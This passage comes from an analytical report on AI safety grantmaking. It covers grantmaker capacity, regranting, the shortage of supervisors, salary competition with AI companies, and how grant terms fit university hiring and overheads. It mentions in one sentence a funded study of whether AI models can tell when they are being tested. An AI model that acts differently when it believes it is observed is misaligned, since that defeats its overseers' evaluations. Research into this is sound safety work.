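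Alexander, the commenter who named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, also doubted that Coefficient Giving needed more grantmakers to spend the next few tens of millions. The five were METR, Apollo, MATS, Palisade, which explains AI risks to policymakers, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. Alexander named them without any investigation. Alexander had also worked as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recruits people for a month or two to recommend millions of dollars in grants to such organisations. Alexander argued that either these evaluators do the job well, and Coefficient Giving could recruit people in the same way, or the job is too hard for them and the fund should stop using them.

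Muehlhauser gives four explanations for such gaps, and more grantmakers would help with two of them: the queue for renewals, and room for more funding that nobody has had time to check. They wouldn't give a grantee a wider range of donors or make a weak plan good enough to fund.

Muehlhauser replied that the part-timers respond to applications, whereas the governance team's new recruits would mostly develop strategy and create projects. Alexander's argument is therefore strongest for well-known organisations that want to grow. It is weak for projects that don't exist yet, because temporary evaluators can only recommend applications they receive.

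On paper, part-time evaluation takes little time relative to the money involved. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, to help direct about $35 million in its 2025 round. Each was supposed to spend about 30 hours, for a total of about 360. Even at 100 hours each, their combined time would have been less than one full-time year.

Recommenders' workload is heavier than it looks, according to *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a recommender in that year's round. The fund asked recommenders to spend one hour looking over 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each, or about 20 seconds per application. The recommender says the required tasks took much more than 30 hours, and doesn't think they read a single application in full. Applicants wait five months from the deadline for a decision.

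According to the same post, recommenders draw a curve for each applicant showing how much good each further dollar would do, and software turns the curves into grants. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could do any good with money beyond $1.7 million. The recommender changed some of the curves after a colleague objected. An evaluator short of time can therefore make a field seem unable to use more money by leaving a curve too low.

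Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that operates the fund, replied to *SFF is very suboptimal* that recommenders were asked to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but had to form opinions on only 50. There had been about 120 proposals the year before. Ashkie added that the fund had approved over $8 million in faster "speculation grants" in April and May 2026.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has taken part in four of the fund's rounds, views it more favourably but agrees about the strain. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz reports sometimes spending several times the official 30 hours, and writes that the process was "clearly breaking down" under more than 200 applications. But the applications were much better than before, and Mowshowitz would happily have given the ones they chose far more money than the round had. Ashkie had estimated the year's rounds at $20 million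 to $40 million. For this fund, at least, money and evaluators' time were both scarcer than good proposals.

Alexander's own grant programme has run into the same limit. It funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). Some rejected applications had great ideas, but the programme couldn't examine them closely enough to feel comfortable funding them. Others missed out because of conflicts of interest or because the money ran out.

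### Waiting for applications, and judging them informally

Some critics think funders would have better proposals if they sought out the right scientists. *Industrializing a small field* (2026) argues that AI safety funders mostly wait for applications, and should instead approach researchers in neighbouring fields and ask what it would take for them to switch. Its example is from cryptography, where Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell developed a way to analyse participants who cheat only if they are unlikely to get caught. Researchers now use it to study how one party could check another's compliance with an AI agreement. The essay finds no public sign that any AI safety funder has offered Aumann and Lindell money to continue.

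Such an approach might well be private, so the lack of a public record proves little. According to the essay, UK AISI's Alignment Project does pay several cryptographers, although only one of those grants is explicitly about verification. Coefficient Giving's grant for Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians is also close to what the essay recommends. But few grantmakers could spot the relevance of a cryptography paper, and those who could would need time to win over its authors. Recruiting scientists this way would therefore ease the shortage of proposals but worsen the shortage of grantmakers, at least at first.

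Another critic, who refereed grants for homelessness services for five years before running an AI policy group, argues that the main AI safety funders are too informal in how they judge the proposals they already have. In the homelessness programme, a written rubric set how many points applicants could earn for each result, such as up to eight for providing as many apartments as they had promised. Independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted, and the scores were public. The critic says that without such rules, grantmakers may drift towards projects they personally like, and applicants can't tell what they are supposed to achieve.

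Coefficient Giving published criteria for its governance call, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and plan for reducing catastrophic risk, and the cost of the project. However, it judged proposals "holistically" and assigned no weights. A points system would make it easier to hand routine decisions to less experienced staff, which could ease the shortage of grantmakers. It would be less useful for research whose results nobody can specify in advance, and it would not help where no one has applied.

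### Spending fewer staff hours per dollar

Funders have tried several ways to give out money without waiting to hire more professional staff. One is regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to someone who knows the field and lets that person choose the grants. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), by the non-profit funding platform Manifund, reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, an average of about $154,000 each. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone has a few contacts or areas of knowledge that others lack.

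Manifund's best example is Timaeus, a research group that got its first $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million. Manifund calculates that if the $143,000 had been an investment, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting in total. But this counts a later grant as a result. The $160 million reflects what Coefficient Giving expects from a much larger organisation, and nobody knows yet what research it will buy. Manifund also picked the example from its greatest successes. Another grant on its list was $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, for six months' work. Bloom used it to release a software library that researchers now widely use to study the inside of models. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what another funder did next.

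Regranting would be hard to expand to the scale of the largest funder. With budgets of $154,000 each, giving away $1 billion would take about 6,500 regrantors, more than four times the estimated number of people in the whole field. Bigger budgets would require fewer regrantors, but they would then have to look beyond the few opportunities they know best.

Regranting is more useful for small grants, which take a large funder almost as much staff time as big ones. If an investigation takes 20 hours, a $50,000 grant uses a hundred times as many hours per dollar as a $5 million grant. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving preferred first grants of at least $200,000 a year and hoped other funders would support anything smaller. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a platform for grants of $5,000 to $50,000 that publishes all its applications, reviews and decisions. If its first round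 goes well, the platform aims to give away about $1 million a month. Individuals can move even faster. According to *Find funding fast*, Leo Gao asked Manifund for help with the logistics of a programme of $10,000 grants, launched it the same day, and had made ten grants by mid-2026.

Oliver Habryka, who helped build the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software, has designed a faster version of the fund's process for many donors at once. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) announced funding rounds every three months, with about $20 million expected in the first. Evaluators can ignore subjects they don't know, and donors can follow the evaluators they trust or choose projects themselves. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For urgent cases, a donor can let a chosen person make grants immediately. If participants in the next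 round also back the project, that round refills the person's budget.

Evaluators receive 2% of the money given on their recommendation, so directing $3 million earns $60,000. This lets donors pay for evaluation by people who would never take a full-time job at a foundation. But the fee depends on how much money an evaluator attracts, not on how well the grants turn out, so donors will have to notice for themselves if an evaluator recommends too much. The first round's recommendations were due around 23 October 2026, about two months after applications closed, compared with five months for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It will take longer to learn whether the choices were good.

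AI can save time on the first reading of proposals. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a trial by a research funder outside AI safety, in which an AI system was about as good as generalist reviewers at identifying which of more than 200 past applications had won funding. It ranked a whole pool of applicants in two days for about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual process. Agreement with past decisions doesn't show that the system would catch good proposals the reviewers had missed, and faster screening doesn't fix a shortage of proposals.

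The faster process that Coefficient Giving adopted in 2026 has moved more money than any of these experiments. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker investigating it. The organisation also cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its funding bar. The 12-day approval for Tsimerman's institute may not be typical, because Tsimerman is a mathematician who has won the Fields Medal, so there was less to check than with an unknown applicant.

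The jump in commitments in August 2026 suggests that the number of grantmakers doesn't set a fixed limit on spending, because each can approve more money by making bigger grants and checking less. If the faster grants turn out as well as the slower ones did, much of the earlier delay was unnecessary, and the critics of procedure were partly right. If they turn out worse, the funder may not find out until the two-year awards come up for renewal in 2028.

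## Why can't funders simply pay for more researchers?

Faster grantmaking gets money to research organisations sooner, but they still have to find people to hire. In a January 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said hiring managers tell the programme that they have the money and a clear need for staff, but that applicants fall below their bar. He also said that many people do some retraining for AI safety and then can't find a job in it. Posts can stay unfilled while applicants go without jobs if those applicants need more guidance than the field's experienced researchers have time to give.

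### Why the shortage of supervisors persists

A junior researcher needs someone who can tell a promising problem from a dull one and notice when an experiment can't answer the question. Researchers call this judgement "research taste", and people probably acquire most of it by working on several projects alongside someone who already has it. A funder can start paying a junior researcher's salary within weeks, but the researcher will still need years to gain that experience.

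Suppose each junior needs a one-hour meeting every week, plus an hour of the supervisor's time to read their code and drafts. Four juniors would take up eight hours of the supervisor's week, and 18 would take up 36. A supervisor with 18 juniors has to give up research almost entirely or give each of them less attention. Yet Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that some managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Teams like that can probably work only if most of their members need much less than two hours of supervision a week.

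Smaller organisations also look for people who can work alone. According to Kidd, once a fast-growing organisation reaches a certain size, it mainly considers whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management and could soon manage others. Someone who would be excellent after a year of close guidance doesn't meet that standard, so they get neither the guidance nor the reference from a well-known researcher that the next employer will want. A few years later, the field has fewer people ready to supervise than it could have had, so its organisations have the same reason to be selective.

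An organisation can reasonably choose not to train junior researchers, because training takes up a supervisor's time and another employer, quite possibly an AI company, may then hire the person. Recruiting someone trained elsewhere is cheaper, but if every organisation does that, few people get trained at all. A larger general grant doesn't change this incentive, but a grant specifically for training might, which is the idea behind fellowships.

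### What employers told MATS

The main evidence for this account is a MATS study, for which John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. He asked them what people they needed and why they struggled to hire them. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, including funders, think tanks, AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety companies and government bodies. Typical interviewees were founders, hiring managers, or leaders of teams and programmes. Most of the interviews concerned technical research, so the findings on governance are based on fewer interviews.

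MATS calls the result a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study". It didn't report how many interviewees held each view or pick the organisations at random, so readers can't use the study to estimate what share of the field lacks supervisors. MATS also has a stake in the findings, because it runs fellowships and the study concludes that fellowships are crucial to hiring. But the central finding is less convenient for MATS, because training more juniors won't achieve much by itself if organisations can't take in those who are already arriving.

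Technical organisations have too few senior people who can supervise. According to MATS, even with funding, an organisation that grows too quickly may overwhelm its supervisors, because each can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality falls. Employers therefore look for experienced researchers who can set their own direction and contribute immediately. They trust the word of a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than interviews, credentials or even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

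Some larger, well-established organisations were an exception. They had the capacity to grow, but internal rules on headcount stopped them. A grant for salaries wouldn't help them unless their management also agreed to create the posts.

AI companies also need safety staff who can turn research ideas into working parts of a commercial product, making it safer without making it worse at following instructions or writing code. Few newcomers can do this, because it takes senior software engineering skills that people usually develop over years in industry, and the companies tend to fill these jobs with their own engineers. In governance, newcomers often lack experience of government. MATS found that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and that they can't learn much of this from reading. It recommends placing them in policy work, for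 example in congressional offices, and giving technical fellows practice on large shared codebases.

The interviewees also thought AI tools were raising the standard for juniors. Some teams at the leading companies said AI had completely changed how they worked within three years, and teams were starting to let AI agents build whole features. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents because they could recognise and correct badly designed code, whereas juniors often accepted what the agent produced and someone had to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If they are right, the jobs in which people used to learn the trade will be among the first to disappear. Coding agents have improved a lot since the interviews, so this may happen sooner than the employers expected.

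Kidd is a little more hopeful about young researchers. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that they have used the newest tools constantly, while some older professionals have hardly touched them. This experience helps them write code quickly, but it is less clear that it helps them judge whether the code is good, which was the weakness the employers described.

MATS had run a similar study in 2024, with 31 interviews. According to Kidd, employers then mostly wanted people who could run experiments within an existing line of research. Hardly any were hiring people to invent new ones, because those who were good at it usually led organisations already. In late 2025 experimenters were still in strong demand, but most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected people who could invent new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the everyday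 experiments. Kidd thinks managers will probably be the most sought after. In both forecasts, demand moves towards skills that take longer to acquire. MATS told a commenter that it hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up.

### How fast can the number of supervisors grow?

Training adds supervisors slowly. As a hypothetical example, suppose a field has 100 supervisors, each of whom trains four juniors over three years, and one junior in ten then becomes a supervisor. Then 40 of the 400 juniors become supervisors, bringing the total to 140, an increase of 40% in three years, or about 12% a year.

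A budget that doubles every year grows eightfold over the same three years. If the field started with $100 million a year, its funding per supervisor would rise from $1 million to about $5.7 million. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments have recently grown even faster than this budget would.

To vary the assumptions, let *k* be the number of juniors per supervisor, *p* the share of juniors who become supervisors, *d* the share of supervisors who leave, and *T* the length of training in years. Then

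annual growth = (1 + *k* × *p* − *d*)^(1/*T*) − 1.

The original example has *k* = 4, *p* = 0.1, *d* = 0 and *T* = 3. Each row below changes only the values it lists.

| Assumption | Supervisors after three years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 140 | 12% |
| Eight juniors per supervisor | 180 | 22% |
| One junior in five becomes a supervisor | 180 | 22% |
| Training takes 18 months | 196 | 25% |
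| 20 of the original supervisors leave | 120 | 6% |
| Eight juniors, one in five, 18 months | 676 | 89% |

Halving the training time has a slightly larger effect than doubling either of the other numbers, because new supervisors can start training others sooner. But training is hard to shorten if judgement comes from seeing projects through. Doubling the number of juniors per supervisor may achieve nothing. If each junior gets half as much attention and only one in twenty goes on to supervise, the field still gets 40 new supervisors.

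The share of juniors who become supervisors probably matters most, since it starts low and could rise several-fold. If half of juniors became supervisors, the field would have 300 supervisors after three years and would be growing by 44% a year. Even if all 400 juniors became supervisors, the field would grow by 71% a year, still slower than a budget that doubles every year.

To keep pace with that budget, the field would need 800 supervisors after three years. Training would supply 40 of the additional 700, and the other 660 would have to come from outside the field. Experienced scientists from other disciplines may already know how to run a group, and so need to learn only the subject. If they are willing to move, recruiting them can add supervisors much faster than training juniors.

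The number of researchers can grow faster than the number of supervisors for a while. Kidd cites McAleese's count of the field, which suggests growth of about 25% a year. At that rate, the 500 people in the example would become 977 after three years. If the number of supervisors grew by only 12% a year, each would then have about six juniors instead of four. The funder would have paid for the extra jobs, but each junior would get less guidance.

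Individual teams grow much faster than this. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that FAR.AI was doubling. A team can grow that fast partly by hiring experienced people from elsewhere in the field, which doesn't increase the field's total number of researchers. The growth of the most successful organisations is therefore a poor guide to how much money the whole field could use.

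### Can non-profits match the pay at AI companies?

In the example, losing 20 supervisors halves the growth rate, and AI companies are the employers most likely to attract them. In January 2026 Anthropic advertised a salary of $315,000 to $340,000 for researchers on its alignment science team. By March its listing for the job, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, had raised the range to $350,000 to $500,000. The job also comes with shares.

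A few non-profits now offer similar salaries. METR's *Careers* promises base pay "competitive with top AI labs", and METR's *Member of Technical Staff* advertises between $286,000 and $503,000. But METR is unusual. Kidd said that MATS pays far less, and thought research scientists at FAR.AI earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though FAR.AI may have raised its pay since.

Most of the remaining gap is in shares, which a non-profit can't offer. Anthropic's staff cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per person per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). The company had 5,300 employees, and $1.1 billion of the cost was share-based pay, according to a Chinese report, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026). Over a year, that is about $830,000 in shares per employee and $450,000 in everything else, including bonuses, benefits and payroll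 tax. METR can match the $450,000 for some of its staff. Anthropic's figures are averages across the whole company, and safety researchers may get more or less.

Shares have already made many of Anthropic's staff rich. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, reports that the listing would leave the average employee with over $40 million, and at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more. A METR researcher on $450,000 would have to work for almost 90 years to earn $40 million before tax. New hires at Anthropic receive shares at a much higher price than early employees did, so they are unlikely to gain as much. The listing might eventually help non-profits, because someone with $40 million can afford to work for any salary, and some of Anthropic's safety researchers may choose to run their own projects once they can sell their shares.

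Funders seem willing to pay more. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that Coefficient Giving and others understand that "you have to pay to play", which fits Coefficient Giving's advice to its strongest grantees. But matching the companies' total pay would greatly reduce the number of researchers they could fund. At $1.3 million per researcher, roughly Anthropic's average cost per employee, $1 billion would pay for fewer than 800 people for a year, compared with 3,300 at $300,000 each. Much of the extra money would also go to people who were already willing to work for less.

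Higher pay doesn't necessarily give the field more supervisors either. If a non-profit hires a safety researcher from Anthropic, it gains a supervisor but Anthropic loses one. The move may still be worth funding, because researchers outside AI companies can criticise them more freely. But the total number of supervisors rises only if the money attracts people from outside safety research or keeps people who would otherwise have left it. Researchers who move from a non-profit to a company can still train fellows, as several MATS mentors at Anthropic and Google DeepMind do.

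The highest salaries are a weaker guide to research quality than they seem. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly estimates that pay ranges from about $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a few stars at the leading companies. It attributes the gap to the superstar effect, the economist Sherwin Rosen's term for small differences in ability leading to large differences in pay. This happens when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly weaker people can't replace them. In its example, a company has enough computing power for only ten large experiments at once. A star gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps because the company can still run only ten experiments, and the third insight is extremely valuable because the company's product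 serves close to a billion people.

A safety non-profit has less reason than a company with a billion customers to pay many times more for a slightly better researcher. It may lose only a little research by hiring a very good one who costs less. But it can't save money in the same way on people who set a research direction. Three researchers who need close supervision don't make up for a missing supervisor, and together they may cost more than one.

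### Do employers turn away good applicants?

Some people who have tried to move into AI safety from other careers think employers have created much of the shortage. They describe applications that drag on for months, and interviewers who care more about familiarity with the field's courses and vocabulary than about professional skill. In their view, there are plenty of capable people, but organisations are bad at recognising them.

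Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that applications to MATS grow by 40% to 70% a year, much faster than the field. Some of the growth may come from advertising or from weaker candidates, but at least some of the additional applicants are probably good. Reliance on personal references also puts outsiders at a disadvantage. An engineer with 15 years' experience in aircraft safety may have excellent judgement, but is unlikely to have worked with anyone whose opinion an AI safety organisation trusts.

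Employers don't seem confident in their methods for assessing researchers. According to MATS, organisations complained that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision, and they wanted to observe fellows for longer. Others asked for four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many candidates. MATS also suggests that mentors fill in a standard assessment of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.

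A shortage of supervisors can cause employers to reject good people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 500 people apply for jobs and 50 of them would do well with little guidance. A lenient screening process passes 40 of the 50, but also 45 of the other 450, so fewer than half of those who pass would do well with little guidance. A strict process passes 20 of the 50 and nine of the others, which raises the share to about 70%. An organisation with spare supervisors could use the lenient process and help the weaker recruits improve. An organisation without them will prefer the strict process, even though it rejects 30 people who would have done well.

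A more accurate process might pass 40 of the good applicants and still only nine of the others. That would double the number of good recruits without requiring any new supervisors, so the critics are right that better selection could help a lot. If it also doubled the share of juniors who later became supervisors, growth in the earlier example would rise from 12% to 22% a year, a large return on the cost of some paid work trials. But the number of supervisors would still grow much more slowly than a budget that doubles every year, so poor selection can't be the whole explanation.

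Organisations could learn more by tracking the people they reject. If candidates they narrowly rejected did equally good research elsewhere, that would suggest the bar was in the wrong place or interviewers were measuring the wrong things. If most of them struggled without close guidance, the employers would have been right to worry about supervision.

### Why research managers are hard to find

Research managers could relieve some of the pressure on supervisors. MATS employs them in Berkeley and London to guide, coordinate and support its fellows, while mentors lead the science. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that people with this mix of skills are most in demand at organisations with 10 to 30 staff. In a smaller team, the founder can usually keep track of everyone.

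The job calls for an unusual combination of skills and experience. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists some familiarity with safety research, strong interpersonal skills and management experience. Kidd compares hiring someone who is both a great people manager and an experienced researcher to hitting two bullseyes. 80,000 Hours also says that the people who care most about AI safety generally want to do research themselves rather than manage other people's.

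Pay may also put people off managing research. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, advertised a research manager's job at $170,000 to $260,000. The lowest salary in Anthropic's March advertisement for alignment researchers was $350,000, so anyone who could do either job has a strong financial reason to choose research. METR offers $250,000 to $450,000 for a research post that includes managing other researchers, and says it might pay much more for exceptional people, but that range is lower at both ends than the one it advertises for technical staff.

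Employers can widen the pool of candidates by lowering their requirements. 80,000 Hours argues that a good research manager often needn't be a great researcher, and that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well. The Center for AI Safety lists significant knowledge of AI safety as "nice to have". Employers can also split the work so that each person needs to be good at only part of it. Kidd says that Google has separate managers for research and for people, and that MATS does something similar with its mentors and research managers.

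The potential gain from hiring research managers is large compared with the cost. Suppose each manager supports five supervisors and saves each supervisor enough time to guide a fifth junior. The 100 supervisors in the growth example would need 20 managers. At $215,000 each, the middle of the Center for AI Safety's range, the managers would cost $4.3 million a year and create 100 more training places, or $43,000 a place. The growth rate would rise only from 12% to about 14% a year, but it could rise further if better-organised training also led more juniors to become supervisors.

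## Do grants fit the way universities hire and budget?

Universities might ease the field's shortage of supervisors because they already employ thousands of people who supervise research. An economist or mathematician who takes up an AI safety problem can guide students through it on a salary the university already pays. But universities hire on their own schedule, and most AI safety grants are shorter than a doctorate.

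### How a research group spends money

A typical group has one permanent academic, several doctoral students and perhaps a postdoc or two (researchers with a doctorate, on fixed-term contracts). Doctoral students usually start in the autumn, months after applying, and need funding for years. The University of Oxford's *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship*, for example, starts in October 2026, so the money has to last until autumn 2030. Postdocs can start in any month, but the university first has to advertise the post and hold interviews, and often has to wait for the new hire to finish a thesis or get a visa.

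Most academics also teach. A grant can free them from some teaching if it covers part of their salary and the department uses the savings to pay another teacher, which is called a buy-out. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) allows applicants to charge for the lead academic's time, for postdocs or for students. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) also allows staff salaries, but neither rule requires a department to release anyone from teaching.

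The funder's contract is with the university, which employs the staff and receives the money. If the academic who leads an Alignment Project grant moves to another university, UK AISI terminates the agreement. Academics sometimes move during a grant. In October 2025, King's College London (2025) advertised a postdoc job on an Open Philanthropy grant, and the team included Osvaldo Simeone of its own engineering department. Five months later, King's College London (2026) advertised a job on the same grant and listed Simeone at Northeastern University London. Simeone wasn't leading that project, but if the leader of an Alignment Project grant made the same move, every job on the grant would be in doubt.

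A large award can be hard to spend even if everyone stays. Suppose an academic wins $5 million over three years and has $4.5 million left after overheads. That would employ ten researchers for all three years at $150,000 each per year. If the group can take on only three new people a year, it will have three in the first year, six in the second and nine in the third. That uses $2.7 million and leaves $1.8 million unspent. If the academic hired all ten at once, supervising them would take 20 hours a week, assuming two hours each as in the previous section, and any teaching would be on top of that.

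Schmidt Sciences, which offers awards of this size, prefers proposals from several academics and laboratories, who can share the supervision. For awards above $1 million, it gives priority to projects that are a main focus for the lead investigator. That makes sense, but it rules out many busy senior academics.

### What the calls pay for

Schmidt Sciences runs a separate call on AI interpretability, which UC Santa Cruz advertised to its researchers in *Open call*. In *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation invites work on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. The AISI Challenge Fund, described in UK AISI's *Grants*, is older and smaller than the Alignment Project.

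| Call | Size of award | Length | Overhead for universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £50,000–£1 million | 6–24 months | None, 20% of labour costs, or a calculated sum |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £50,000–£200,000 | – | – |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | $50,000–$5 million | 6–24 months for a single project | 10% of direct costs |
| Science of Trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and above | 1–3 years | 10% of the award |
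| AI Interpretability | $300,000–$1 million | 1–3 years | 10% |
| Multi-agent safety | Up to $300,000, or $300,000–$1 million | 1–2 years | 10% if Schmidt Sciences pays |

Open Philanthropy offered the most varied funding in its call. Besides grants for single projects, it offered quick money for access to AI models, general support for research institutes, start-up funding for new organisations, and packages for academics setting up their first laboratory. It also invited people to apply for an academic package if they thought they might go into industry instead.

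UK AISI's documents give different lengths for Alignment Project grants. In *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, UK AISI expects projects to last four to six months. In its answers to applicants, it applies that length only to projects it funds directly, and recommends 6 to 24 months for the programme in general. At least one grantee, the ELLIS Institute, a research institute in Tübingen, got the full two years. Its grant, announced in February 2026, would pay five researchers to work full time on whether AI models can tell when they are being tested (ELLIS Institute, 2026).

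The smallest awards would not employ a postdoc for long. King's advertised a postdoc job in alignment at between £45,031 and £52,514. If the salary is £48,000, employer's taxes and pension add a quarter, and overheads are 20% of labour costs, the postdoc costs £72,000 a year before any computing or travel. A £50,000 grant would pay for about eight months, and £200,000 for two years and nine months. The Alignment Project's average award, about £450,000, would pay for three postdocs for two years, with a little left over.

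A doctoral student is cheaper per year but needs funding for longer. If living costs and fees come to £35,000 a year, a four-year PhD costs £140,000, and a £50,000 grant runs out after 17 months. A bigger grant may not cover all four years either. When an applicant asked whether the Alignment Project could fund a doctoral scholarship that continued beyond the project, UK AISI replied that students could work on the project but that it didn't intend to pay for a full four-year PhD.

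American awards can be small too. Ohio State's *Event Recap* (2026) lists a Schmidt Sciences award of $92,364 to one academic and another of $500,000 to three. If a student there costs $80,000 a year plus 10% overhead, the first award pays for one student for about a year, and the second pays for one student per academic for just under two years. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that, in Canada, four Alignment Project grantees will each get up to $165,000 a year. That might support a postdoc and a student.

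Schmidt Sciences funds projects for up to three years, but it pays in one-year gifts and doesn't guarantee the later ones. It decides on each later gift after reading an annual report on progress and spending. One applicant asked whether universities could therefore offer students and postdocs only one-year contracts. Another expected foreign partners to have trouble hiring. Schmidt Sciences answered that it can pay for several years upfront for particular posts if the law or the university requires it, as French law does for some postdocs. An academic whose university merely prefers to have the money first may have to persuade it to accept the risk that later gifts won't come.

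### Who pays for the building?

Research also uses offices, libraries, accountants and lawyers. Universities pay for these centrally and recover the cost through a charge for overhead, or indirect costs. Many charities cap this charge to keep more of each grant for research, so universities have to cover the rest from other income. The University of California's *Challenges to Full-Cost Recovery* argues that even the full rates universities negotiate with the American government don't cover the true cost.

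Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving both cap indirect costs at 10%, but they calculate the percentage differently. Schmidt Sciences allows 10% of the total award, or $100,000 in an award of $1 million. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities to 10% of direct costs, or about $91,000 in a grant of the same size. An academic who reuses a Schmidt Sciences budget for Coefficient Giving could therefore exceed the limit by about $9,000. The sum is small, but the mistake can send the budget back to the university's grants office. UK AISI reported in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* that budgeting was a common source of confusion for applicants.

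Some universities won't accept a low cap on overhead without a plan to make up the difference. Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs* sets out a pilot policy, in place since November 2025, under which the Faculty of Arts and Sciences and the engineering school ask for at least 15% overhead on most foundation grants. On a project with $500,000 of direct costs, Coefficient Giving would pay up to $50,000 in overhead and Harvard would ask for $75,000. The academic can cover the other $25,000 by charging part of their own salary or some office costs to the grant, or by using discretionary funds. Charging salary may not reduce their teaching, because the money replaces salary the university was already paying. If they can't cover the gap, they can ask for a waiver, but Harvard rarely gives one.

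Under the same policy, Harvard expects research grants from foreign governments to cover overheads of at least 68.5% of most direct costs. A Harvard team with $500,000 of direct costs, $400,000 of it for staff, would owe up to $342,500 in overheads. The Alignment Project's quickest option would pay $80,000 of that. UK AISI also lets applicants calculate their actual overheads, which might close some of the gap, but it reviews the figure and takes longer to process the grant. Harvard won't accept a grant until such shortfalls are settled, so an academic could win an award and still be unable to take it.

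UK AISI pays 100% of the costs it considers eligible, whereas some funders expect the university to contribute. But it excludes contingency funds, so a budget can't include a reserve for a late start. It also excludes staff training, on the grounds that teams should already have the skills they need.

### From the call to the first day of work

The Alignment Project planned to move quickly. Applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. Shortlisted teams had until 15 October to submit a full proposal, and UK AISI aimed to announce its decisions between 5 and 19 November. Winners then had two weeks to sign the agreement and would ideally start within two weeks of signing. On that timetable, the last projects would have begun by about 17 December.

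The UK government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, almost seven months after the call opened and three months after the last planned decision date (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Some winners knew earlier, since the ELLIS Institute published its news on 10 February.

Applicants worried even about the original timetable. One told UK AISI that starting within two weeks of a decision "does not allow time for recruitment of any researchers", and that any delay in hiring would take time away from the project. UK AISI replied that teams could build recruitment into their timelines, and that it wouldn't reject a strong proposal just because the team needed time to hire. It would also consider later starting dates, including for new academics who were still forming a group.

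Two job advertisements suggest that recruitment can take more than six months. On 9 February 2026, the LSE advertised for a *Research Officer in Economic Theory and AI Alignment* on a UK AISI grant. On 24 February, King's College London advertised for a *Postdoctoral Research Associate in Mechanism Design for AI Alignment*, on a project that UK AISI had selected and a British research council was funding. Neither advertisement names the Alignment Project. Both posts could start as late as 1 September 2026, which would leave 16 months of funding at the LSE and 18 at King's.

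The King's contract ends on 29 February 2028, which would fit a two-year grant beginning on 1 March 2026. The table shows how many months different recruits could work on grants that begin on that date and aren't extended.

| Length of grant | Existing staff, 1 March 2026 | Postdoc, 1 June 2026 | Postdoc, 1 September 2026 | Student, 1 October 2026 | Student, 1 October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
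| 6 months | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 24 months | 24 | 21 | 18 | 17 | 5 |
| 36 months | 36 | 33 | 30 | 29 | 17 |

A six-month grant is useful only to an existing team, unless the grant can start later. On a two-year grant, a student who begins in October 2026 has funding for 17 months of a four-year doctorate. The supervisor would have to find about £90,000 elsewhere for the other 31 months, at £35,000 a year.

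The three-month delay probably disrupted the recruitment of doctoral students more than that of postdocs. Decisions in November would have reached academics before many universities' winter deadlines for doctoral applications. Many of those deadlines had passed by late February, so a supervisor without a suitable candidate who had already applied might have had to wait until October 2027 for a student to start. The 2026 Schmidt Sciences call, with proposals due on 17 May and decisions in the summer, is also awkward for an October start. A foreign university that hasn't yet shown it is equivalent to an American charity may wait up to 90 more days for that check.

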